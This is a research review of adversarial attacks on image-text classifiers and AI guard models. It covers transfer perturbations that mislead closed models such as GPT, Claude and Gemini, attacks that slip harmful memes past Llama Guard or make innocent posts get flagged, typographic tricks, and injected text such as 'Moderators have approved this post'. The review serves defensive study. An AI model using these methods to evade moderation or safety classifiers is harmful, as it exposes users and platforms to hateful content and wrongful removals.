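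Aafaq and colleagues trained a separate network to generate the perturbations and tested them on two captioners whose encoders were not hardened against attack. The altered image received exactly the same caption as the target image in 32% to 64% of cases for Show-and-Tell and 39% to 67% for Show-Attend-and-Tell. The higher rates required large changes. The smallest limit on the perturbations was equivalent to about 6 of the 255 brightness levels, and the largest was more than 30, nearly four times the usual limit of 8.

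One proposed explanation for why Show-Attend-and-Tell was easier to fool is that it uses the visual features for every word, while Show-and-Tell receives them only once, at the start. If so, a captioner that relies more on the image gives an attacker more influence over its wording. Two captioners are too few to establish this, and they also differ in other ways.

If a company's captioner uses a public encoder, as many do, keeping its language model private offers little protection against this kind of attack. The attacker can also use text as the target. CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on pictures and their captions, represents both as lists of numbers in the same space, so an attacker can alter an image to bring its features closer to those of the words "a bunch of roses". *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier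 work found image targets more effective than text targets, and that most later attacks have used images.

### Reaching closed models

The encoders of GPT, Claude and Gemini models are secret. Attackers therefore use substitutes, typically several versions of CLIP, and look for one perturbation that brings the picture close to the target for all of them. In its basic form the attack minimises

Σₘ [1 − cos(fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target))], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

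where fₘ is the m-th substitute encoder. The cosine is 1 when two lists of features point in exactly the same direction. The hope is that a picture that looks like roses to several different encoders will also look like roses to one the attacker has never seen.

Li and colleagues ran four earlier attacks on GPT-4o, and the best succeeded on 42% of 100 images. The main change in their own attack, M-Attack, is that at every step it cuts a random piece out of the altered picture, enlarges it and compares it with the target. This forces all parts of the picture to carry some of the target's features. M-Attack succeeded on 95% of images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

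Comparing whole pictures gave the closest match on the substitute encoders but the lowest success rate on the closed models, evidently because the attack was exploiting peculiarities of the substitutes. Using several encoders helps because the attack then depends less on the peculiarities of any one. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, and success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash, each less than a third of the rate with all three.

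Yuan and colleagues' attack, FRA-Attack, also filters the gradient. It weakens the fine-grained part, which they consider more specific to each encoder, and keeps the smoother part. On 1,000 pairs of images, the attack succeeded 44.5% of the time against GPT-5.4, 50.8% against Gemini 3 Flash and 76.8% against Claude Opus 4.6. These rates aren't directly comparable with M-Attack's higher rates because they use a stricter definition of success. Under M-Attack's definition, they would be 75.4%, 84.4% and 94.2%.

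Yuan and colleagues also ran M-Attack itself, which shows how the same method fares against successive models. Its success rate fell from 95% on GPT-4o to 55% on GPT-5.4 but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81% on Claude Opus 4.6, so a newer and more capable model is not automatically harder to fool. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes its encoders, so outsiders can't tell why the trends differ.

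The attacks have improved. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called IAU-FOA. It compares whole pictures and also matches groups of patches in the altered picture with similar groups in the target. It varies brightness and colour balance while computing the perturbation, so that the result does not depend on one exact rendering. In a smaller test on six commercial models, the success rate fell from 85.5% to 69.2% without the patch matching and to 67.5% without the variation in brightness and colour.

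In August 2026, the researchers tested the attack on five then-recent commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of images for each. The strongest earlier attacks they compared it with were M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack.

| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
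| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

The GPT-5.6 models looked fairly robust under the two older attacks but much less robust under the new one, so a low success rate may only mean that nobody has found an effective attack yet.

None of these attacks needs to query the target model. VISTA, the attack in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), can use queries to decide where to perturb the image. It covers parts of the image with grey squares, asks a model to describe what remains, and measures how much the answers change. It then concentrates the perturbation, which still comes from substitute encoders, on the parts that changed the answers most when covered. With 121 queries per image to the target model, VISTA succeeded on 97% of 100 images against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% against Claude Sonnet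 4.6, by M-Attack's definition of success. When it queried an open model, Qwen3-VL, instead of the target, the rates were only 4 to 6 points lower. Limiting how often strangers can query a captioner would therefore do little to stop this attack.

The size of the budget matters more. All the headline results for closed models allow changes of 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in other tests. Yuan and colleagues measured the average success of FRA-Attack against three closed models at four budgets:

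| Budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 4% | 28% | 60% | 80% |

VISTA likewise dropped from 70% to at most 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy halved the budget, though it still reached 82% on GPT-5. White-box attacks need much less distortion because the attacker knows the target model. M-Attack's perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about nine brightness levels, compared with roughly half a level for the white-box attack Show-and-Fool, though part of that gap may be due to the age of Show-and-Tell, the model Show-and-Fool attacked.

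### How researchers score success

Show-and-Fool, the encoder attack of 2021 and M-Attack all report a best success rate of about 95%, but they define success differently. Chen and colleagues required Show-and-Fool to produce the exact target sentence, while Aafaq and colleagues, who designed the encoder attack, accepted any caption that scored above 0.15 on METEOR, which compares the words of two sentences and allows for synonyms. For the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground", the caption "a dog that is laying down on ground" counted as a success.

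Recent studies of closed models mostly follow a procedure that Li and colleagues used for M-Attack:

1. The model under attack describes the target picture, in response to a prompt such as "Describe this image."
2. The same model describes the altered picture.
3. A language model, usually GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1.
4. The attack counts as a success if the rating reaches a threshold.

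These studies therefore measure control over a caption, not over a label, because no classifier takes part.

Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3, as did Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, while both Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used 0.5 for their main results. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy scored the query-assisted version of VISTA at four thresholds and found that the choice makes a great difference.

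| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

The altered images are the same in every column, so the same attack succeeds against GPT-5 almost every time by the loosest standard but about a quarter of the time by the strictest.

Li and colleagues also measured success with keywords. They labelled each target picture with a few words, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o check which of them a description mentioned. M-Attack got GPT-4o to mention at least one keyword in 82% of its descriptions, but all the keywords in only 13%. By the similarity score, 95% of the descriptions were successes, so at least 13 of the 100 passed without mentioning any keyword.

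The results for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, raise a further doubt about the threshold of 0.3. Yuan and colleagues included some older attacks that hardly work on current models. At this threshold, three of them succeeded on no more than 11% of pairs for almost every model, but on 54% to 68% for Gemma. Many of Gemma's descriptions are probably similar enough to reach 0.3 whatever the pictures show. It seems unlikely that Gemma is so much easier to steer, because at 0.5 the same attacks succeeded on only 11% to 16% of pairs, and FRA-Attack did worse on Gemma than on any other model. Scoring unaltered pictures in the same way would show how many pairs pass by chance.

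However, people largely agree with the automatic score. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three annotators to judge, without seeing the automatic verdict, whether 300 descriptions matched the intended target. By majority vote, the annotators accepted 77.7% of the descriptions, while 79.3% passed the automatic threshold of 0.3, and the two verdicts matched in 93.7% of cases. Rewording the request for a description changed the success rates by at most three points. So for these models, a score of 0.3 usually means that the description is of the target scene, even if many details are missing.

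More seriously, two studies disagree about the same attack on the same model. At a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 77% of pairs in Yuan and colleagues' test and on 9% of images in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's. Chance can't explain the gap, and both studies used a budget of 16/255 and 300 steps. However, they used different sets of substitute encoders and may have prepared the images differently. At a threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% and Yuan and colleagues 42.1%, which gives some independent support to the 77% figure. Still, testing a particular captioner is a more reliable way to learn how robust it is than using a published rate.

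Neither threshold reliably shows whether an altered image would change a classifier's label. Suppose the target picture shows red roses in a glass vase, and the model describes the altered skunk as "some flowers". That description would fail a strict threshold, yet it would probably make the classifier treat the insulting meme as a compliment. A description that mentions both roses and a skunk might pass a loose threshold without changing the label.

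Some failed attacks might still serve the attacker's purpose. Li and colleagues found that when earlier attacks failed, the models often called the picture "blurry" or "abstract". The share of such vague answers ranged from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for another on Gemini 2.0. A caption that leaves out the skunk could be enough to make the meme look harmless to a classifier, even if it doesn't mention roses. Published success rates leave these cases out, so they may understate the danger to a caption-only pipeline.

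The tests on closed models may also overstate how much control an attacker would have over a meme's caption, because they used ordinary photographs, whereas a meme has large lettering on top. Yuan and colleagues say they did not design FRA-Attack for line drawings or for pictures with a lot of text, such as screenshots. The lettering might also help a captioner recognise the subject despite the perturbation, or the captioner might describe the words correctly but get the picture wrong.

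## How do end-to-end image-text classifiers fail under attack?

In an end-to-end classifier, gradients flow from the label to the pixels without passing through a caption, so a white-box attacker can use PGD to optimize the image directly to change the predicted label. The main obstacle is the accompanying text, because the model also uses it to classify and an image-only attack leaves it unchanged.

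### How models combine image and text

Models differ in where they combine the image and text, a step called fusion. In early fusion, image features and words enter one network, which relates them to each other throughout its layers. In mid fusion, separate encoders turn the image and text into two lists of numbers, and a small network processes the two lists joined end to end. Late fusion averages the image and text features, or the predictions made from each, near the end. These names vary between studies. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026), for example, uses "early fusion" for what is called mid fusion here.

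With late fusion, an attacker who controls only the image can change the system's decision even when the text classifier is confident. Suppose a text classifier gives a meme a 90% probability of being harmful, and the system averages this with the image classifier's probability. If the attacker pushes the image's probability down to 0, the average is 45% and the meme passes. In mid fusion, the image's features may shift the score further because they are not limited to the range from 0 to 1. In early fusion, a perturbed image can also change how the network processes the words.

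A classifier that uses a shared embedding such as CLIP's compares or combines separate lists of numbers for the image and the text. An attacker can change the image's list without knowing the text or even the task.

### Hateful memes in 2020

Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test of these designs in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, attacking six classifiers trained on the Facebook memes. They argued that real attackers usually know part of a system, because companies build classifiers from public datasets and off-the-shelf components.

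Three of the classifiers used "grid features" from an image network trained together with the rest of the model. One used late fusion, one mid fusion and one early fusion. The other three used early fusion and took "region features" from Faster R-CNN, a public object detector that developers typically use without retraining. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 25/255, three times the usual limit.

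| What the attacker has | How the attacker alters the image | Labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | PGD on the model's own label | 98% (grid), 24% (region) |
| The training data | PGD on a similar classifier | 44% (grid) |
| The public object detector | Copying another picture's features | 45% (region) |
| Public image classifiers | PGD on several of them at once | 12–17% |
| No expertise | Random noise of similar size | 5–8% |

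*Average share of memes classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it*

The attacker with the object detector used the dataset's benign confounders. For the skunk meme, this would mean altering the picture until its detector features resembled those of the roses picture with the same words. Evtimov and colleagues could test this on the 483 memes that had a counterpart with the same text and the opposite label.

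The 24% attack success rate for region features understates the model's vulnerability, because an attacker with access to the whole model also has the detector and could use the attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The detector discards overlapping boxes, and PGD can't follow a gradient through that step, just as it can't follow one through a caption. The researchers therefore had to attack the system in two separate stages, and they call the 24% a lower bound.

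Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the fusion method made little difference to a model's vulnerability, but their image results are averages over groups of three models, and only the group with grid features included more than one fusion method. A difference did appear when an attacker who had the training data altered both the image and the text. That attack flipped 73% of labels for the mid-fusion model and 67% for the early-fusion model with grid features, the two highest rates.

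Image attacks also did more damage than text attacks, although the researchers describe the models as heavily dependent on text. Even scrambling the words until they were unreadable flipped no more than 30% of labels. These findings are compatible because a model's reliance on an input for ordinary memes doesn't determine how far an attacker can push that input. Still, pixel and letter changes have no common scale, and the image attack budget of 25/255 is generous.

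These exact rates are out of date. The six models classified only 59% to 63% of memes correctly before any attack, when guessing would give about 50%, so many of their correct labels were probably close calls and easy to flip. The gap between random noise and a deliberate attack matters more today than the rates themselves, because some researchers still use noise to test robustness. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) describes a newer meme detector as robust because it kept 75.5% accuracy when random black and white pixels covered parts of the memes. In the 2020 experiment, noise flipped at most 8% of labels where PGD flipped 98%, so a test with noise is a poor measure of robustness to deliberate attacks.

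### Later tests of fusion

Altering one input can make a multimodal model fail even when its other inputs are intact. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested this on models with three inputs. One model used video, sound and a transcript to judge whether clips of film reviews were positive or negative. The transcript was the most informative input, but altering only the video, by at most 8/256, reduced accuracy from 79.8% to 51.2%, about the same as guessing. A model trained without the video did better than the attacked model, with 73.4% accuracy.

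That model concatenated the features, but averaging failed too. On a second task, recognising actions in kitchen videos, altering only the picture cut verb accuracy from 59.0% to 0.1% with concatenation and from 56.8% to 0.3% with averaging. Perturbations computed on a single-input model also worked on the combined model, so the attacker didn't need to know the other inputs or how the model fused them.

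Yang, Lin and colleagues then added a network that looks for the input that is inconsistent with the others and reduces its influence. This raised accuracy on the film reviews to 69.9% under the video attack, even though the attacker knew about the defence. This would be harder to do for memes, because two inputs can't form a majority and many memes work because the picture and the words don't match.

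Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, attacked CLIP, which uses a shared embedding for images and text, and ALBEF, which fuses the two inputs. They found no clear advantage for either design. Both models used the same type of image encoder and had to find the right text for a picture. With only the image altered, the attack succeeded more often against CLIP on one dataset (56%, compared with 49% for ALBEF) and more often against ALBEF on another (49%, compared with 41% for CLIP).

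They also tested ALBEF and another fused model, TCL, on deciding whether a sentence follows from a picture, a three-label classification task similar in form to judging a meme. With a budget of only 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit, PGD on the label succeeded on 77.3% of pairs for ALBEF and 72.5% for TCL. Also changing a word of the text raised these rates by only two to four points. Image attacks aimed at ALBEF's internal features instead of its label succeeded on at most 42% of pairs. A direct gradient from the label therefore seems to give the attacker a real advantage, which a caption-only pipeline removes.

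More recent models that use early fusion are still vulnerable. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked FuseLIP, which converts a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed vocabulary and processes them together with the words. On a retrieval task that combines image and text, FuseLIP's accuracy fell from 71.8% on unaltered images to 7.4% under attack at 2/255 and 0.8% at 4/255.

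### Guard models

Multimodal guard models, which screen conversations with chatbots, are the current systems most similar to meme classifiers. A guard model receives a picture and its accompanying text and returns "safe" or "unsafe", usually with a category such as violence.

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack on Meta's guard model of the same name, which has 11 billion parameters and can judge either the user's request or the chatbot's reply. The researchers used PGD on the images in 100 harmful conversations. They assumed white-box access, which is realistic because the model is public.

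| Largest change to a pixel | Harmful requests judged safe | Harmful replies judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

These percentages include cases that the model missed without any attack. Of the requests it originally caught, the model missed about 62% under the attack at 8/255. That figure may understate the model's vulnerability, because the attack used a step size of 0.1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, each step was about three times as large as the 8/255 limit, and smaller steps might have found more successful perturbations.

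The results for replies are the best evidence that unaltered text can stop an image attack from changing a label. Even with a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the picture entirely, the model still flagged 73% of the harmful replies. Chi and colleagues explain that the model classifies a reply mainly by its words, which contain the harm. The words of a request may not reveal any harm. In their example, a user asks "how do I buy this" about a photograph of several objects, and the answer depends on which object the user means. The skunk meme's text also has to be read with its picture.

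Chi and colleagues didn't test whether an attack could make a safe conversation look unsafe, because they didn't consider that a useful goal. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain why someone might want to do this in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. An attacker could put doctored pictures of pets or landscapes online so that a competitor's service would refuse to help people who used them in ordinary requests. On a social network, the same method could get innocent posts removed.

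The attacker in this scenario doesn't know what text the user will write. Shi and colleagues therefore combined two objectives:

L = −log P(unsafe | x + δ, t) + λ · D(x + δ)

The first term raises the probability of the verdict "unsafe" for sample questions t. The second term, D, is low when the picture's features resemble those of a collection of truly unsafe images, and λ sets the weight of D. Using a collection helps because a perturbation that copies a single image may pick up its irrelevant details. The attack succeeded 38% of the time with one unsafe image and 82% of the time with 50.

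The paper tested four guard models on everyday photographs, with new requests written for each one. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the models rejected between 75.6% and 85.9% of these harmless inputs, a slightly wider range than the 78–84% in the paper's summary. At 8/255, they rejected between 70.4% and 80.6%. They rejected at most 0.4% of inputs when the pictures were unaltered. The attacker could usually also choose the category an input was wrongly flagged under, such as violent or sexual content.

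The innocent text did not help prevent these errors. Llama Guard 3 Vision still flagged the altered pictures 75% to 78% of the time when they came with no text. This makes sense for a model that should flag a conversation if either input is dangerous, since a polite question does not make a violent picture safe. An attacker may therefore need to control only one input to get a harmless post removed, but may have to overcome evidence in both to get a harmful post approved.

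An older attack was weaker when the attacker couldn't predict the text. It succeeded on 96.5% of photographs with the questions used to compute the perturbation, but on 68.7% with new requests. Unpredictable text would not help against someone posting a hateful meme, because that person chooses both the picture and the words. Keeping the model secret is a better protection. Perturbations made for one of the four guard models worked on the others less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the models' different vision encoders.

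### When does unaltered text protect the label?

For simple mid-fusion models, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, derived a size below which no change to the image can alter the label. If r is the smallest change that could do so, then

r ≥ (c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β) / (c₁τ₁)

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ measure how strongly the image and the text favour the correct label, c₁ and c₂ are the weights the model gives them, and β is a constant. The sensitivity τ₁ is the most that ζ₁ can change for a given change to the pixels. r is the size of the whole perturbation, not the largest change in any one pixel.

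If both weights are 1 and β is 0, a slur printed over a landscape might score 3 towards "harmful" from its text and −1 from its image, for a total of 2. The skunk meme might score −1 from its text and 2 from its image, for a total of 1. With equal sensitivity, the guarantee for the first label covers changes twice as large as the guarantee for the second. The intact text in the skunk meme helps the attacker because, on its own, it points to the wrong answer.

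Singh and colleagues found that most hateful memes in the Facebook dataset pair a harmless picture with hateful text. Relying heavily on the text would therefore protect a classifier against pixel attacks on many of these memes.

Studies disagree about whether these classifiers rely more on text or images. Aggarwal and colleagues found that a meme classifier trained without captions relied mainly on text. In *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, however, Hee, Lee and Chong (2022) found that the image contributed more in the models they examined. Either input alone can be fairly informative. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, a text-only classifier correctly labelled 73.1% of memes in a harmfulness test, and an image-only classifier 71.3%.

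The image or the text alone can also determine a larger model's output. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* examined 144 memes that the model had refused to judge. When given only the image, the model refused half of them again. The paper attributes the other refusals to the text, although the combination of image and text could also have caused them.

We can't tell which input is easier to attack just from knowing which one a model relies on. In the formula, vulnerability to an image attack depends on c₁τ₁, the image's weight times its sensitivity, so an image with a low weight can still be the easier target if its sensitivity is high. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise found that equally strong attacks on different inputs did different amounts of damage, and that concentrating on the more fragile input worked better.

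CLIP's image and text inputs seem about equally fragile on the Facebook memes. *Understanding Adversarial Weakness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that PGD on the image cut the F1 score from 75.0 to 62.3. Attacking the text also cut it to 62.3, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that images are the weaker side. Attacking both gave 61.1, so the second attack added little, unlike in the 2020 experiment.

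All of this assumes that the attacker cannot alter the text. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) studied classifiers that receive two images made from the same financial data, and found that late fusion helped mainly when the attacker could alter only one of the images. A moderation system that extracts a meme's words from its pixels may lose that protection.

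## What if the attacker changes words instead of pixels?

Someone who wants to get a hateful meme past a classifier can misspell a slur, replace it with a code word, or add words to the picture, none of which requires computing a gradient. These edits may be plainly visible, unlike an 8/255 perturbation. They reach the classifier either through the text that accompanies the picture or as lettering in the picture itself.

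### Edits to the accompanying text

Both designs pass the accompanying text to the stage that chooses the label, so a captioner gives no direct protection against changes to that text. A caption-only pipeline may be more vulnerable, because its final stage receives only that text and a short caption. Nobody appears to have measured this difference.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists over-sensitivity to keywords and failure to detect coded hate among the errors that vision-language models make on hateful memes. An attacker could exploit the first to get innocent posts removed and the second to get hateful posts approved. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* describes memes that use "vegetable" as slang to insult disabled people, a word that a keyword filter is unlikely to block.

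Other edits should change the label. Singh and colleagues made 2,479 harmless counterparts of Facebook memes by replacing the hateful text with neutral text and keeping the visual features. A classifier that still labels these memes hateful has probably learned to associate the picture with hate.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) studied changes to single characters because word substitutions often change a text's meaning. The study used CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, to sort news articles by topic. Earlier work had hardened only the image encoder against attacks. Changing one character per article cut accuracy from 74.4% to 44.7%.

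Their training method, LEAF, minimises

‖f₀(S) − f(S′)‖²

where f₀ is the original text encoder, f is the one being trained, S is a sentence and S′ is a damaging misspelling of it. To find S′, the method puts a space at 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position that does the most damage. It then tries 50 random characters there. The misspelling may not create a new English word. Otherwise the encoder would learn, for example, to treat "cat" and "car" as the same thing. Without this rule, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 65.5%, compared with 74.7% before the text training.

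LEAF raised accuracy under one-character changes from 44.5% to 63.2% for a CLIP model whose image encoder was already hardened, and accuracy on unaltered articles hardly changed. Training on random misspellings gave about half of this gain. When photographs were searched by caption and two characters in the caption were changed, standard CLIP ranked the right photograph first for 30.7% of queries, compared with 40.2% for the version with both encoders hardened.

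With a standard image encoder, hardening the text encoder left accuracy under a 2/255 pixel attack at 0%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test an attack that alters both inputs together. LEAF is also useful only for classifiers that use CLIP's text encoder. LLaVA uses only CLIP's image encoder and processes text with a language model, while PromptHate processes text with RoBERTa, so neither would benefit directly.

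### Simple edits to memes

To change the text in a meme, an attacker has to edit the image. In *HateProof*, Aggarwal, Mathew and colleagues (2023) tested three classifiers against nine edits that a person with little technical knowledge could make. They ran Google's character recognition on every altered meme instead of using the datasets' transcripts. Two of the classifiers, UNITER and VisualBERT, use early fusion. The third combines RoBERTa with an image network and joins their features near the end.

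| Edit | Misogynistic memes | Facebook memes | COVID-19 memes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the word "LOVE" in tiny letters | 0.3 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Blur the text | 1.1 | −0.3 | 8.2 |
| Black and white dots on the text | 0.7 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| A few dots on the whole meme | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Many dots on the whole meme | 5.0 | 2.9 | 12.3 |
| Newspaper-print effect | 10.0 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Swap some pixels | 1.3 | 1.6 | 13.8 |
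| Swap many pixels | 6.0 | 4.3 | 27.1 |
| "LOVE" and dots together | 9.4 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

*Percentage fall in F1 score, averaged over the three classifiers. Negative numbers are improvements.*

The largest single drop was 28.2%, for VisualBERT on the COVID-19 memes. The abstract's figure of up to 10% fits the average over all nine edits for the worst-affected classifier. None of the edits was optimised against a particular model, so an attacker who did that could probably cause larger drops.

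Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that image edits are more severe than text edits. However, their image edits covered the whole meme, including its lettering, so they may have spoiled the recognised text as well as the visual features. It is also unclear why adding the word "LOVE" failed, since it had misled text-only hate classifiers in earlier work. The letters were only five pixels high, and "CARESS" gave the same results, so the recognition software may have missed both words.

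The paper also reports on two kinds of protective training for UNITER. Combining them restored its performance on the Facebook memes on average, but recovered less than one percentage point of the loss on the COVID-19 memes and worsened the results on the misogynistic memes.

These classifiers are now old, and none was caption-first. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer test, with more than 4,500 posts in which the picture contains a hidden word that makes the post harmful. In some pictures, objects such as seashells spell out the word. In others, the whole scene forms it. For example, the bodies, hair and picnic mats of a family on a beach are arranged to spell "die".

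Twelve multimodal models read 29% to 91% of the words made from objects, but at most 2.1% of those formed by a whole scene. The abstract attributes the 2.1% to GPT-4o, but the results table lists 2.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Four people who knew to look for a word found 95.75% of the scene-formed ones. Among 114 people who had not been told to look, 64% to 71% of judgements on such posts were correct. Qwen2.5-VL-72B recognised 11.3% of these posts as harmful, compared with 97.5% when the same words appeared in plain black type.

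A larger language model didn't help. Qwen2.5-VL read 0.5% of the scene-formed words with 7 billion parameters and 0.6% with 72 billion. But when Li and colleagues retrained only the vision encoder of the smaller model, on 500 examples of each type, the figure rose to 89.3%. The problem therefore seems to lie in the encoder, so a better text classifier could not solve it in a caption-only pipeline.

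### Writing that overrides the object

Hidden writing works because the model fails to read it, whereas a typographic attack uses writing that the model reads too readily. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes the original demonstration by Goh and colleagues in 2021, in which CLIP classified an object with a handwritten label on it as the thing named on the label. CLIP learned from web pictures and their captions, so its features for a picture of the word "goose" resemble its features for a picture of a goose.

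Models that generate text have the same weakness. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, printed a wrong answer on each picture and asked multiple-choice questions about it. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at recognising objects fell from 97.8% to 35.6%, and InstructBLIP's from 97.8% to 66.4%. Letters only six pixels high still reduced accuracy by 11%. An attacker can also use CLIP to find words that work against other models. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, used CLIP to choose words similar to each picture, and the method also worked against InstructBLIP. It lets an attacker put a different word on every picture, so a filter that looks for repeated text is less likely to detect the attack.

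*Not What You Asked For* also cites *SCAM* (2025), which tested 99 vision-language models and found that typographic attacks lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Models with larger language components were less susceptible. Later tests in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had mixed results. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 resisted better than the 4-billion one, but the 14-billion version of InternVL3.5 did worse than the 8-billion one.

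### Suppressing the effect

Liu and colleagues wanted to stop CLIP's image encoder from responding to text in pictures. The encoder contains hundreds of attention heads, small units that each pass on selected information from parts of the picture. They broke down each head's output into separate concepts and looked at which pictures activated them. For most heads these pictures showed similar objects, but for some they had little in common except lettering. The researchers then blocked those heads from passing information from the picture to the summary that CLIP uses for classification.

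Average accuracy over five versions of CLIP rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. An earlier method of the same kind, *Dyslexify* (2025), reached 63.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by one point on average, although the largest encoder lost 3.3 points. A variant that suppresses a head only when it is unusually active reduced that loss to 0.4 points, but gave less protection.

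The method did much less for current multimodal models, which answered multiple-choice questions about pictures with misleading text:

| Model | No misleading text | Hardest attack | Hardest attack, heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.6% | 46.1% | 47.5% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.9% | 64.5% | 66.1% |

On the easier attacks, switching off randomly chosen heads in Gemma helped about as much as switching off the selected ones. Liu and colleagues add that the defence might not work against very faint or heavily warped lettering.

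This approach has a more basic problem for meme classifiers, which need to read the text in an image. *Dyslexify* warns that its altered encoders are unsuitable for tasks that benefit from text recognition. An encoder that takes instructions is one way to avoid this problem. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that the prompt "Ignoring text, what is the object?" considerably improved accuracy under typographic attack, and that the same encoder could still read text when instructed to.

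A caption-first pipeline could also use text-recognition software to read the words and a captioner that cannot read to describe the scene. *Detecting and Understanding Hateful Contents in Memes Through Captioning and Visual Question-Answering* (Anaissi, Akram and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that already has separate components for reading text and for neutral captioning. Using a captioner that cannot read in such a system looks promising, but nobody seems to have tested this against an attack.

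### What each design does with the writing

Suppose the attacker writes "roses" in a corner of the skunk meme. A captioner might leave out the word and produce "a skunk in the grass", or include it and produce "a skunk, with the word roses in the corner". Both captions still mention the skunk. But the word might instead override the object and produce "a bunch of roses", which hides the skunk from the text classifier.

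The third caption is possible because the encoder can retain both the object and the word. Cheng and colleagues first made CLIP choose between the true object and the printed word. When they added options such as "an image of a cat with the word dog written on it", accuracy improved by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one. A captioner can mention both the object and the word, while an end-to-end classifier must choose one label. Published studies of these attacks score answers or object labels, and nobody seems to have counted how often captioners produce each type of caption.

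Pipelines like PromptHate erase the meme's text before captioning, so the effect of an added word depends on whether the recognition software finds it. If it does, the word goes only to the text classifier, along with the rest of the meme's text. If it doesn't, the word stays in the picture and may change the caption. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), a test of moderation models on disguised Chinese characters, presents the same characters both as text and as an image for a similar reason. An image may preserve shapes that a language model's text processing handles badly, but the model may misread them.

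In the second stage, the language model may treat the added words as evidence about the meme. In PromptHate, for example, a friendly word in the picture could change the output from "bad" to "good". A newer language model might also treat a sentence such as "Moderators have approved this post" as an instruction and follow it. An end-to-end model receives the same sentence as image features and might follow it too. Researchers have measured the effects of injected instructions on web agents, but apparently not on matched caption-first and end-to-end classifiers.

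Cheng and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of a captioning step when they had LLaVA-1.5 describe each picture before answering. Misleading text lowered the model's accuracy by 42.3 points when it answered directly. The loss fell to 31.6 points when the prompt told it to focus on the visual aspects of the picture, and to 19.7 points when the prompt also asked for a detailed description. Writing the description therefore seems to have helped beyond the instruction to focus on the picture. However, the same model wrote the description and gave the answer, so the result may not carry over to a caption-only pipeline.

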